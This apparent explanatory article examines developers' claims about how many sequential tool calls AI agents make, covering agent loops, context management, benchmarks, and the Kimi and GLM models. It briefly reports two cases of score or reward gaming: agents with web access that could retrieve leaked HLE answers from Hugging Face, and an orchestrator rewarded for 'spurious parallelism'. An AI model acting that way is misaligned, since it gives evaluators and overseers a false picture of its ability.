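# How many tool calls in a row AI agents can make: the developers' claims and what they measure

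## What a sequential tool call is and how calls are counted

A tool call is a request by a language model to an outside program, such as a search engine, a web browser or a code interpreter, whose result then goes back to the model. An AI agent is a model that makes such calls repeatedly until it has finished a task. In November 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking and announced on its Kimi website that the model could make "up to 200 – 300 sequential tool calls without human interference". Forecasters of AI progress care about this number because it looks like a measure of how much work one can hand to a model at a time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures that by how long the same tasks take human experts. Whether the number of calls is also a good measure depends first on what developers count, which varies between them.

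### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is the text of the instructions, the question and everything that has happened so far. It reasons, then writes a tool call. A program outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the updated context. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a call.

Take an invented question: how tall is the lighthouse nearest to the birthplace of the composer of the opera *The Salt Road*?

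1. The model searches for the opera's title and finds the composer's name, Ana Brandt.
2. It searches for Brandt's biography and finds the birthplace, a port named Vell.
3. It searches for lighthouses near Vell and gets two candidates with their coordinates.
4. It runs a few lines of code to work out which of the two is nearer.
5. It opens that lighthouse's page, which gives a height of 31 metres.

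Then it answers. The run took five steps, a step being one round of reasoning followed by an action, and each step held one call. The order matters, since the model cannot look up Brandt's birthplace before it has the name Brandt. But suppose that at step 4 it had compared the coordinates without running code and opened both lighthouses' pages at once. The run would still have had five calls, but in four steps. A run's sequential depth is the number of steps that had to happen one after another, and if a model can make calls in parallel, the number of calls can exceed the depth.

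Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, treat a run as an alternating series of model outputs and tool results. Let $y_k$ stand for what the model writes at step $k$ (its reasoning and its tool call), and let $h_k$ stand for the history up to that point, meaning all earlier outputs and their results. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to its next output, the probability of a run of $T$ steps on a question $q$ is a product with one factor per step:

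$$P(\text{run} \mid q) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid q, h_k)$$

The question and the history together are what the model has to read before it acts, and the history gets longer with every step.

In the lighthouse run, $T$ is 5, but nobody fixed that number in advance. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses at each step either a tool with its arguments or a special action, Finish, which ends the run with an answer. The model therefore determines the length of the run, unless the testers cut it off. The paper also defines the agent's goal as the reward for the task minus a weighted penalty, and lists the number of calls as one part of that penalty. By this measure, an agent that needs fifty calls to find the height of the lighthouse does worse than one that needs five.

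### Why long runs are hard

Tool results take up a lot of space in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Kimi K2 Thinking's window was 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If 300 steps all stayed in the window, each could use about 850 tokens for the reasoning and the tool result together, and many web pages are longer than that. Long contexts also cause problems before the window is full. Sun and colleagues point out that models make poorer use of relevant information in very long contexts and may follow instructions less well, and that the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates every token to the others, grows with the square of the length.

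Mistakes also stay in the context. If the lighthouse agent picks the wrong Ana Brandt at step 2, every later search is about the wrong port, and the context holds several pages of accurate text about that port. Xu and colleagues list this build-up of early errors among the weaknesses of strictly sequential agents. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of a mistake that ruins the run, only about 5% of 300-step runs would finish without one. This estimate is too pessimistic, because real agents often notice their errors and go back. Still, a model that gets through hundreds of steps and answers correctly must either make very few serious mistakes or be good at recovering from them.

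Developers use context management, a set of rules for dropping, hiding or summarising earlier material, to let a run grow many times longer than the context window. The simplest rules hide old tool outputs or drop the whole history once the window fills up. A common alternative, compaction, replaces the history with a summary. According to Steel.dev, a company that keeps a public list of agents' test results, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 on web research with a budget of 10 million tokens and compaction at 200,000.

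OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed. To address this, OpenAI's coding tool Codex lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows. Sun and colleagues instead trained a model to open a branch for each subtask and keep only a short account of the outcome when the subtask is done. With at most about 33,000 tokens in view at a time, their agent answered 62.0% of a set of hard search questions, compared with 54.0% for the same base model trained to work with its full history in a window ten times as large.

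The choice of rule can change a score considerably. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 78.6% on the search benchmark BrowseComp with a rule that discards everything, and at 69.0% with a simple form of folding. Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, scored 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% with no context management. The rule plausibly matters less when the window is large, but two models are limited evidence. Context management also changes what a long run shows, because a model at step 300 may have only the last few steps, or a summary, in its context.

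### Four ways to count

Suppose a developer tests a model on three questions, in runs A, B and C, and stops any run that reaches 300 steps. The model makes one call per step, except at 60 steps in run C, where it makes three calls at once to open three pages.

| Run | Steps | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 240 | 360 |

The step limit is 300, and the average number of steps is 100. The longest run observed has 240 steps and 360 calls in total. A press release about run C could report any of these figures as "tool calls", and the largest is more than three times the smallest.

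Testers choose the step limit. The research institute Epoch AI allows 50 actions per attempt in a test of web research on saved pages, and Moonshot allowed Kimi K2 Thinking 300 steps in its search tests. Some agents have more than one limit. Steel.dev describes AREX-2, a small Chinese research agent, as having up to 300 inner turns and 1,500 turns overall. A high limit shows that the testers were willing to pay for long runs, but the model may not have used that many steps. If a run stops at the limit, the model had not finished.

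Average call counts tend to be far lower than the advertised figures. When Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 search questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, it averaged 14.2 calls per question and got 79.3% right. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, it averaged 42.6 calls. Their own folding agent made more calls than GPT-5 on both tests (19.2 and 96.5) but scored lower on both, so a model that makes more calls than another doesn't necessarily get better results. Call counts also depend partly on the quality of the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), the paper that introduced the test of the same name, reports that a better search engine raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% while it made fewer searches. Averages on the original BrowseComp may well be higher, since the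 live web is messier than a fixed collection.

The longest observed run is the most impressive figure and the hardest to interpret. In April 2026, Moonshot reported on the Kimi site that Kimi K2.6 had made more than 4,000 calls over 12 hours in a single coding task. This shows that such a run is possible, but without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether it was typical or the best of many.

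Some figures are totals across several agents. Moonshot's Kimi page for K2.5 describes a "swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents making up to 1,500 calls between them, or 15 each if spread evenly. The K2.6 announcement raises the maximums to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, or about 13 steps each. It also reports about 4,000 calls in a single long coding run, and only that run bears on how long one agent can keep going.

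Moonshot's "up to 200–300" sequential tool calls is evidently some kind of maximum, because "up to" rules out an average and "sequential" rules out a total over parallel agents. Moonshot doesn't say in its announcement whether this is the longest run observed or roughly what the step limit permitted. It also doesn't give an average or the share of runs that got that far.

### The benchmarks behind the 2025 claims

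Moonshot backed its claim with scores on two tests, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Both give credit only for a run's final answer, which a second language model compares with a reference answer. OpenAI's o3-mini did this for Kimi K2 Thinking. The number of calls doesn't affect the score, and a correct guess earns as much credit as a proven answer.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, has 1,266 questions. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* page describes the answers as short and easy to check, with the evidence scattered across the open web. In a sample question on Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page, the agent must find the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one a former assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. No single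 search will find it, so the agent has to think of candidates and check each against the clues. The benchmark produces long runs because most candidates fail.

Moonshot compared Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 60.2% with a "human baseline of 29.2%". The baseline comes from OpenAI's original study, in which the people who had written the questions tried to answer one another's. They could use the web but no AI assistant, and they could give up after two hours. They answered 367 of the 1,255 questions (29.2%), but only 317 of those answers matched the reference, so the share they got right was nearer 25%. They were capable searchers but not specialists in each question's subject, and many might have found more with a whole day. The baseline therefore measures what a person finds in about two hours of browsing, not the limit of human ability.

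By late 2026 the best systems scored far above both numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra working as a single agent. Systems of several agents score slightly higher. Steel.dev lists four parallel copies of GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, and R&D World (2026) gives 93.3% for a multi-agent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, compared with 88.0% for the same model alone. The top five entries on Steel.dev's list in October 2026 were within two points of each other. Scores have little room left to rise, and BrowseComp now does little to distinguish the leading models.

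HLE is an exam rather than a search task, with 2,500 public expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, some multiple-choice and some short-answer. One published example is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest*, the question writers aimed for answers that are easy to verify but can't be found with a quick internet search. The best model at the exam's launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

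Developers report HLE scores with and without tools, and the gap gives some idea of how much the calls contribute. Kimi K2.6's score rises from 34.7% to 54.0% when the model can search, browse and run code. Claude Mythos 5's rises only from 59.0% to 64.5%, according to R&D World. The stronger model needs no tools for most of the questions it answers correctly, so a high HLE score is weaker evidence of skill in long runs than a high BrowseComp score. A model with web access may also find the exam itself, so Moonshot blocked the site Hugging Face during its tests. Kimi K2 Thinking's score was 51.3% without the block, compared with 44.9% with it.

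In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest HLE score with tools, at 65.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the original HLE under "legacy evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and includes a variant named HLE-Diamond in its main index.

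## Longer runs in Kimi-Researcher and GLM-4.5

In June 2025, five months before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, Moonshot released a web research agent that already made fairly long runs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports averages of 23 steps and more than 200 web addresses per task. In August 2025 Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, reported that its model GLM-4.5 answered more BrowseComp questions correctly as it took more steps. Both companies presented long runs as a way to get better results and explained how a model learns to keep going, but neither made clear how much of the improvement came from the extra steps.

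### How Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher

There were two established ways to build such an agent. In a hand-built workflow, engineers divide the job among several prompted models, such as a planner, a searcher and a writer, and set the rules for passing work between them. The rules suit particular models, so engineers have to revise them when the models change. In imitation learning, engineers fine-tune one model on recorded demonstrations. Good demonstrations of long web searches are scarce, and the model learns habits that fit particular versions of the tools.

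Moonshot used end-to-end reinforcement learning instead. A single model attempts a question many times and receives a reward when its final answer is right (an outcome reward). Training then makes the choices in the rewarded runs more likely. Nobody specifies how many searches the model should make or when it should open a page.

Kimi-Researcher had an in-house parallel search tool, a text-only browser and a tool for running code. Because it could search in parallel, 23 steps could cover more than 200 addresses, or about nine per step. Moonshot doesn't say whether the model opened all of those pages or only saw many of them in search results, so the 200 is not a count of tool calls.

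Moonshot created training tasks that were impossible, or at least much slower, without a particular tool, because a model that can answer from memory learns little about searching. It also created tasks that required both long reasoning and tools. An automated pipeline generated most of the questions and answers, then filtered out the ambiguous, incorrect and trivial ones, partly by checking how the model did over repeated attempts.

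The main training algorithm was REINFORCE, one of the simplest in the field. After each run it changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that every output becomes more likely in proportion to the reward credited to it. In the notation used earlier for the probability of a run, a correct run of $T$ steps shifts the parameters in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} r\,\gamma^{T-i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q, h_i)$$

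Here $r$ is the reward for the final answer, and the gradient term is the direction in which the output at step $i$ becomes more probable. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward for steps long before the end.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.95 (Moonshot gives no value) and that one run reaches the right answer in 10 steps and another in 30. The last step receives the full $r$ in both. The first step receives $0.95^{9}r$, or about $0.63r$, in the short run and $0.95^{29}r$, or about $0.23r$, in the long one, so an opening search receives almost three times as much reward when it leads to the answer quickly. Kimi-Researcher learned to make long runs even though this rule favors short ones. The discount applies only to correct runs, so if wrong answers receive nothing, a long run that succeeds still receives more reward than a short one that fails.

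How strong that preference is depends on $\gamma$, but a later experiment gives some idea. In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller research agent with the same discount and compared it with one trained without it. The discount cut the average run from 19.13 steps to 18.04, and average accuracy over six benchmarks was slightly higher, at 49.1% against 48.3%.

Longer runs also needed room in the context window. Moonshot AI reports that an agent that kept everything could overflow its window within 10 steps. Moonshot's context management kept important information and dropped documents the model no longer needed, which let single runs go past 50 steps. In an early comparison, a model trained with context management took 30% more steps than one trained without it and performed better, though Moonshot doesn't say by how much.

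### What raised the HLE score

Kimi-Researcher scored 26.9% on HLE with one attempt per question. With four attempts, it answered 40.17% of the questions correctly at least once. Moonshot says the model started at 8.6% and that the rise came "almost entirely" from reinforcement learning. The single-attempt score was competitive in mid-2025. Chen and colleagues list OpenAI's Deep Research at 26.6% and Google's at 26.9%.

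As evidence about training, though, this before-and-after comparison is limited, because it comes from the developer and the starting point is poorly specified. The post doesn't say whether the model that scored 8.6% could use the three tools, how many steps it was allowed, or whether it had context management. If it answered without tools, part of the 18-point rise came from gaining web access. That benefit can be large, since access to tools raised the later Kimi K2.6's score on HLE by about 19 points.

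Even if the tools were the same at the start and end of training, the scores couldn't separate the effect of more steps from that of better searching. A trained agent may write sharper queries, pick better pages, or notice sooner that a candidate answer is wrong. Separating the two would require comparing the model before and after training at the same number of steps, and Moonshot reports no such test. Its ablation comes closest, but context management changes what information the model has in its context as well as how long it can continue.

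Chen and colleagues offer better evidence on this point, though for a different model. They fine-tuned their agent on successful runs, then applied reinforcement learning. The second stage raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 49.1%, and HLE accuracy from 25.3% to 28.8%, while runs grew only from 16.45 steps to 18.04. Most of that gain probably came from better choices at each step. But the comparison covers only the last stage of training, and Kimi-Researcher improved by far more.

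Their experiments also suggest that context management alone can make a large difference. Their agent rebuilds its context at every step, keeping only the question, a running report of its findings, and the latest action with its result. It scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, while an agent that kept its whole history scored 25.4%, even though the second agent had the same training data and a larger context window. When they prompted OpenAI's o3 to work in the same way, without any training, it scored 12.7 points higher on BrowseComp than it did with the usual method. If Moonshot introduced context management between its two HLE measurements, that may explain some of the rise.

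### How Zhipu trained GLM-4.5

GLM-4.5 is a general-purpose model with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes training it as an agent on two kinds of task whose results a program can check. In the software tasks, the model worked on real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub and had to pass tests. For the web-search tasks, an automated pipeline produced some of the questions by chaining together facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. For the rest, people helped extract facts from several web pages and obscure some details, which produces questions much like BrowseComp's.

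The model made $K$ runs on each question $x$, and training compared the reward for each run $y_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(x, y_j)$$

If two of eight runs are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct runs more likely, with $A_i = +0.75$, and the six wrong ones less likely, with $A_i = -0.25$. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing, so the questions can't be too easy or too hard for it. Training adjusts the probability only of text the model wrote, not of the web pages that the tools returned.

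Zhipu rewarded each search run for the accuracy of its final answer, but if the model wrote a tool call in the wrong format, Zhipu stopped the run and gave it zero. Formatting calls reliably matters more as runs get longer, but the model may not need a special rule to learn it. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that extra rewards for correct formatting, which are common in training such agents, are unnecessary.

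Reinforcement learning on long runs is slow because the model gets no reward until it finishes a run. Zhipu therefore used rounds of self-distillation. It trained the model with reinforcement learning until progress levelled off, then used the improved model's responses, instead of the original demonstrations, to fine-tune a better starting model. Reinforcement learning then resumed from that model on harder tasks.

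Zhipu bases its claim about run length on a chart of BrowseComp accuracy against "interaction turns", which are steps in the sense used here. The company says accuracy rises smoothly with the number of turns, but its discussion of the chart gives no figures for the rise. It contrasts agents, which can use extra computation to look in more places or test their own code, with reasoning models, which use it to write more before they answer. GLM-4.5's headline score on BrowseComp was 26.4%, compared with 18.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 28.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

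A rising curve of this kind could mean that a higher limit lets agents answer questions they would have failed if testers had cut them off after a few steps. It could also mean that agents do better when they search for longer than they would have chosen to, which is a stronger claim.

### Higher limits and forced continuation

The IterResearch agent is a good test of the weaker claim because its context stays within 40,000 tokens however long it runs. Chen and colleagues gave it 200 BrowseComp questions and raised the step limit from 2 to 2,048. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, with the steepest gains between 16 and 128 steps, though the paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5% for the same limits. The result supports Zhipu's observation and extends it to much higher limits.

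But with a limit of 2,048 steps, the agent used 80.1 on average, about 4% of the limit. The average number of steps levelled off along with accuracy. Once the limit was high enough for most runs to finish before reaching it, raising it further made little difference. The "2048 interactions" in the paper's abstract are the step limit.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, tested the stronger claim on GLM-4.5 itself, using 100 BrowseComp questions and their own search tools. They found that agents often don't use all the calls they are allowed. When they raised the limit for Alibaba's Qwen3 model from 15 calls to 50, it made only slightly more calls and its accuracy fell. So they tried budget forcing, which meant giving the agent more calls each time it answered and telling it to explore alternatives.

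One round of forcing more than doubled GLM-4.5's calls and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Several rounds raised Qwen3's accuracy from 8% to 18%. With only 100 questions, GLM-4.5's eight-point gain could be partly luck, but both models improved. Further forcing brought smaller gains and eventually made the results worse. The paper suggests that very long runs strain a model's ability to reason coherently. An agent repeatedly told to keep looking also seems likely to abandon some correct answers.

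Separate attempts at the same question worked better. With 32 independent runs per question, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once on 67% of the questions, compared with 16% for a single run. But one answer still has to be chosen from the 32 runs, and a majority vote was right on only 40.8% of the questions.

Zeng and colleagues got around this by having a model check the candidate answers. One BrowseComp question asks for a 1992 video game, with several clues about other games in its series. Finding the game means searching a huge space, but checking a proposed title takes only a few lookups. GLM-4.5 needed 75.3 calls on average to find a candidate answer and 18.0 to verify one. A majority vote over eight runs gave 35.7% accuracy. Adding another 24 runs took about 560 calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%, while checking the answers from the original eight took about 100 calls and raised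 it to 45%.

The full system, GLM-4.5 Heavy, combines one round of forcing with 32 parallel runs and repeated checks. The 2026 version of *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that it scored 54.0% on BrowseComp and that such systems gained up to 20 points on benchmarks of this kind. But GLM-4.5's gain is 35 points if measured from the 19% it scored in the team's unforced single runs. The Heavy system's score is about twice Zhipu's 26.4%, and most of the additional calls went into separate runs and checks rather than into one longer chain.

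Parallel runs also complicate comparisons between agents. Gao et al. (2026) report in *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* that their agent ASearcher outperformed Kimi-Researcher only after they gave ASearcher a summarising tool and combined the answers from 16 runs. Kimi-Researcher's headline scores are for single attempts.

### Why better agents often make fewer calls

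Across different models, those that search more do tend to score higher. On BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection, GPT-5 and o3 averaged more than 20 searches per question and got well over half right with the better of two search engines. Alibaba's older Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search and got about 10%. A model that hardly searches can't find obscure facts. Among models that do search, the relation is looser. *BrowseComp-Plus* includes results for two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, each at three settings for how much the model reasons:

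| Reasoning effort | 20B: searches | 20B: accuracy | 120B: searches | 120B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 13.4% | 2.2 | 24.9% |
| Medium | 13.6 | 29.9% | 9.6 | 37.6% |
| High | 23.9 | 34.6% | 18.4 | 42.9% |

Both models search more and answer better at higher effort, the same pattern Zhipu reported. But the larger model at medium effort beat the smaller one at high effort while making well under half as many searches. Higher effort also means more reasoning between searches, so even the gains within one model don't come purely from searching more.

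Accuracy depends on whether the searches turn up the right documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when the testers gave it all the relevant documents, but 35.4% when it had to search for them. The quality of the tools matters for the same reason. When Zeng and colleagues changed the auxiliary model that reads and organises search results for GLM-4.5, accuracy fell from 19% to 12%, although the number of calls stayed about the same.

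Counting rules also affect these comparisons. *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, counts a call once even if it contains several queries, so an agent that bundles its queries has a lower count than one that sends them separately.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern during training. The researchers trained small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to solve problems using a code interpreter. The strongest agents reasoned at greater length before each call and made fewer calls, of which more than 70% succeeded. Weaker agents called the tool often after little reasoning, and many of those calls failed. The reward included a small bonus for each call, but the best training recipes also penalised very long outputs, which may have kept the number of calls down. Mathematics also favours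 reasoning over tool calls, since a model can work out a proof by reasoning alone but cannot learn the contents of an unread web page that way.

Even for web search, a short run can be a good sign. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran three agents eight times on each of 150 BrowseComp questions. One of the methods they tested for choosing among the eight answers was to take the one from the run with the fewest tool calls. This crude rule did much better than an average single run:

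| Model | Average single run | Run with the fewest calls |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.3% | 56.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.2% | 67.3% |

The rule compares runs by one agent on one question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the result. Most likely, an agent stops soon after it finds an answer that fits all the clues and keeps searching when it hasn't found one. If so, a long run is often a sign that the agent is struggling, and cutting it short wouldn't make its answer right. The rule also depends on the question having a single answer. Lee and colleagues found that it lowered MiniMax-M2.5's score from 9.7 to 5.3 on a set of hard medical questions that call for long, complete replies.

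## Kimi K2 Thinking's 200–300 calls and the later claims of thousands

Moonshot had described Kimi-Researcher by its average run, 23 steps. For Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, it gave a maximum instead. The announcement gives the figure as "up to" 200–300 sequential calls near the top but drops the "up to" in its section on search. Moonshot made a stronger claim in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the downloadable model. According to the copy on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, K2 Thinking stays coherent over 200–300 consecutive calls, "surpassing prior models that degrade after 30–50 steps".

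Moonshot doesn't name those earlier models or describe a test in which they degraded. The card also doesn't give the average or distribution of run lengths, or the success rate for runs of different lengths. NVIDIA's version of the card, *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025), repeats both claims and lists Moonshot's method of collecting testing data as "Undisclosed".

### The step limits behind the figure

According to the announcement's footnotes, Moonshot limited each HLE run to 120 steps, with up to 48,000 tokens of reasoning per step. On the search tests, including BrowseComp, it allowed 300 steps and 24,000 tokens per step. The top of the advertised range, 300, is therefore the step limit on the search tests, so it doesn't show where the model would have stopped or failed without that limit. The HLE score is no evidence for chains of 200–300 steps, because no HLE run could go past 120.

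Moonshot reports that in one run the model solved a PhD-level mathematics problem with 23 interleaved rounds of reasoning and tool calls, which is less than a tenth of the advertised maximum of 300 calls.

The model can't have used its full reasoning budget at every step of a long run. When a run overflowed the 256,000-token window, Moonshot hid all the earlier tool outputs but kept the model's reasoning. Ten steps of 24,000 reasoning tokens each would nearly fill the window. Even with every tool output hidden, a 300-step run has room for only about 850 tokens per step, so the longest runs must have consisted mostly of short thoughts, with an occasional long one.

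### Reasoning between calls

Earlier reasoning models often did all their thinking before acting. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that K2 Thinking reasons again after each tool result.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the search for Ana Brandt turns up two people of that name, and the model reasons that only one of them was alive when *The Salt Road* was first performed. If the program running the agent keeps the search results but discards the reasoning, the model has to work out again at the next step which person is meant, and it may choose differently. Moonshot AI therefore tells developers, in the documentation for its current models, to send back the model's complete messages, including the reasoning, throughout a run. It also warns that old reasoning takes up context and that developers pay for it.

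The charges add up over a long run. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning at each of 300 steps, it produces 150,000 tokens but rereads about 22 million tokens of its earlier reasoning. At the launch prices that DeepLearning.AI lists, the rereading costs a little over $3 and the writing less than 40 cents. Time is a bigger problem. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) puts the speed of Moonshot's standard service at about 8 tokens a second, so 150,000 tokens would take more than five hours. The faster, more expensive service would take about 50 minutes.

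### Scores, leaked answers and token use

Moonshot compares K2 Thinking with K2 0905, an earlier model of the same size and design that didn't reason before acting. The HLE figures are for the questions without images.

| Test | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, no tools | 7.9% | 23.9% | 26.3% | 19.8% |
| HLE, with tools | 21.7% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 32.0% |
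| BrowseComp | 7.4% | 60.2% | 54.9% | 24.1% |

The jump on BrowseComp from 7.4% to 60.2% is by far the strongest evidence that Moonshot's new training made the model better at long searches, but it doesn't show how many calls the successful searches took. The lead over GPT-5 is less certain, because Moonshot ran its own model but took GPT-5's BrowseComp score from published results, which may have used different tools and limits. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the release, in *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), that the scores were Moonshot's own.

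AI developers use Hugging Face to share datasets, including test questions with their answers. With the site unblocked, K2 Thinking scored 51.3% on HLE. That is about the same as the 51.0% scored with the site blocked by Moonshot's "heavy mode", which runs eight attempts at once and combines them. Some of the gain from unblocking the site may have been legitimate, because it also has useful technical material. Blocking it also doesn't remove copies of the exam elsewhere on the web. HLE scores with tools are hard to compare unless each developer says what it blocked.

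In tests that Artificial Analysis ran the day after the release, K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens, more than any other model the firm had tested and about twice as many as GPT-5. The technical report on Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, describes how the company retrained K2 Thinking with a token limit that it switched on and off. The limit applied only to problems that the model already solved often enough. The retrained model used 25–30% fewer tokens with almost no loss in performance, mainly because it repeated fewer checks and mechanical calculations.

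Outside tests by Artificial Analysis and METR didn't check the claim that K2 Thinking can make 200–300 tool calls in a row. Artificial Analysis measured 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model acts as a customer service agent with tools, its highest result for any model. But it didn't run BrowseComp, and it ran HLE without tools. METR measured the length of task the model could finish, not the number of calls it could make.

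### Kimi K2.5 and the difference between total and critical steps

By early 2026 Moonshot itself was criticising long chains of tool calls. The K2.5 report cites K2 Thinking as an example of a system whose running time grows in proportion to its number of steps, causing "unacceptable latency". Moonshot's solution was a swarm, in which an orchestrator agent creates sub-agents and gives them parts of the task to do at the same time.

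To measure such a system, Moonshot divides a run into $T$ stages. In stage $t$ the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and may start a group of sub-agents, of which the $i$-th takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps. The stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

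Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 20 steps. The total is 43 steps, but only 1 + 20 = 21 are critical steps, which had to happen in sequence. A fourth sub-agent with another 20 steps would raise the total to 63 and leave the critical steps at 21. Dividing the original 42 sub-agent steps equally, 14 each, would cut the critical steps to 15 and leave the total at 43. Critical steps measure the sequential depth of a run, while the "1,500" in K2.5's publicity is a total. Moonshot called these 1,500 "tool calls" when it announced Kimi K2.5 and "steps" when it announced K2.6.

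A total is also easy to inflate. During training, Moonshot gave the orchestrator a small reward for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to do everything alone. But the orchestrator could earn this reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, which the company calls "spurious parallelism." Moonshot added a second reward for subtasks that the sub-agents completed, and reduced both rewards to zero by the end of training so that only the result counted.

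On BrowseComp, Moonshot limited the orchestrator to 15 steps and each sub-agent to 100. If the orchestrator sends out sub-agents only once, a run can't exceed 115 critical steps, well under half of K2 Thinking's limit. The swarm still scored 78.4%, which Moonshot reports as a gain of 17.8 points over a single K2.5 agent. But that agent had no context management, and any run that overflowed its context window counted as a failure. When Moonshot let the same agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, so the swarm's advantage over a single agent with context management was 3.5 points.

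The savings in time were larger. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many separate facts, the swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. Such a task is easy to divide among sub-agents, but in the lighthouse question each search needs the previous answer, so extra sub-agents would have little to do.

### Two long coding runs by Kimi K2.6

In April 2026 Moonshot went back to long runs by a single agent. The Kimi K2.6 announcement describes two in some detail. In one, the model wrote and tuned a program in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run a small language model on a Mac. In the other, it reworked exchange-core, an eight-year-old open-source program that matches buyers and sellers on a financial exchange.

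| | Inference program | exchange-core |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 12 hours | 13 hours |
| Tool calls | over 4,000 | over 1,000 |
| Calls per hour | about 330 | about 77 |
| Rounds of optimisation | 14 | 12 |

The first run has four times as many calls as the second, but both took almost the same number of hours and rounds of optimisation. The model made a call about every 11 seconds in the first run and every 47 seconds in the second. Moonshot doesn't explain the difference, which probably has several causes. An agent can open ten files with ten calls or with one short script. Some calls return at once, while others start a performance test that runs for minutes. The model may also think for longer between calls on harder code. Because a call count depends on how finely the agent divides its work, 4,000 calls need not be four times as much work as 1,000.

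K2.6 more than doubled exchange-core's throughput. Its inference program went from about 15 tokens a second to about 193, but the 15 was presumably the speed of the model's own first version. LM Studio, an existing application for the same purpose, is a better comparison, and the finished program was about 20% faster than that.

Moonshot's ordinary tests remained much shorter than these runs. Its *Benchmark Best Practice*, a guide to testing K2.6, recommends a maximum of 300 steps for BrowseComp, HLE with tools and the SWE-bench coding tests, the same limit K2 Thinking had on search tasks five months earlier. The 4,000-call run is therefore a single demonstration, well outside the range in which Moonshot measured success rates, and no outside group seems to have published a replication.

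### GLM-5.1 and the vector database

Zhipu released GLM-5.1 in the same month with a still larger figure. VentureBeat reports that the model made more than 6,000 tool calls over 655 iterations while completing a vector database, a program that searches a large collection for the items most similar to a query. The model started from a skeleton written in the programming language Rust. The finished database had to answer as many queries per second as possible while finding at least 95% of the true best matches.

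The search speed rose in jumps. Around iteration 90, the model switched from scanning the whole collection to searching only the most promising clusters, which raised the speed to 6,400 queries a second. Around iteration 240, it added a rough first pass before the precise comparison, which raised the speed to 13,400. The final speed was 21,500 queries a second.

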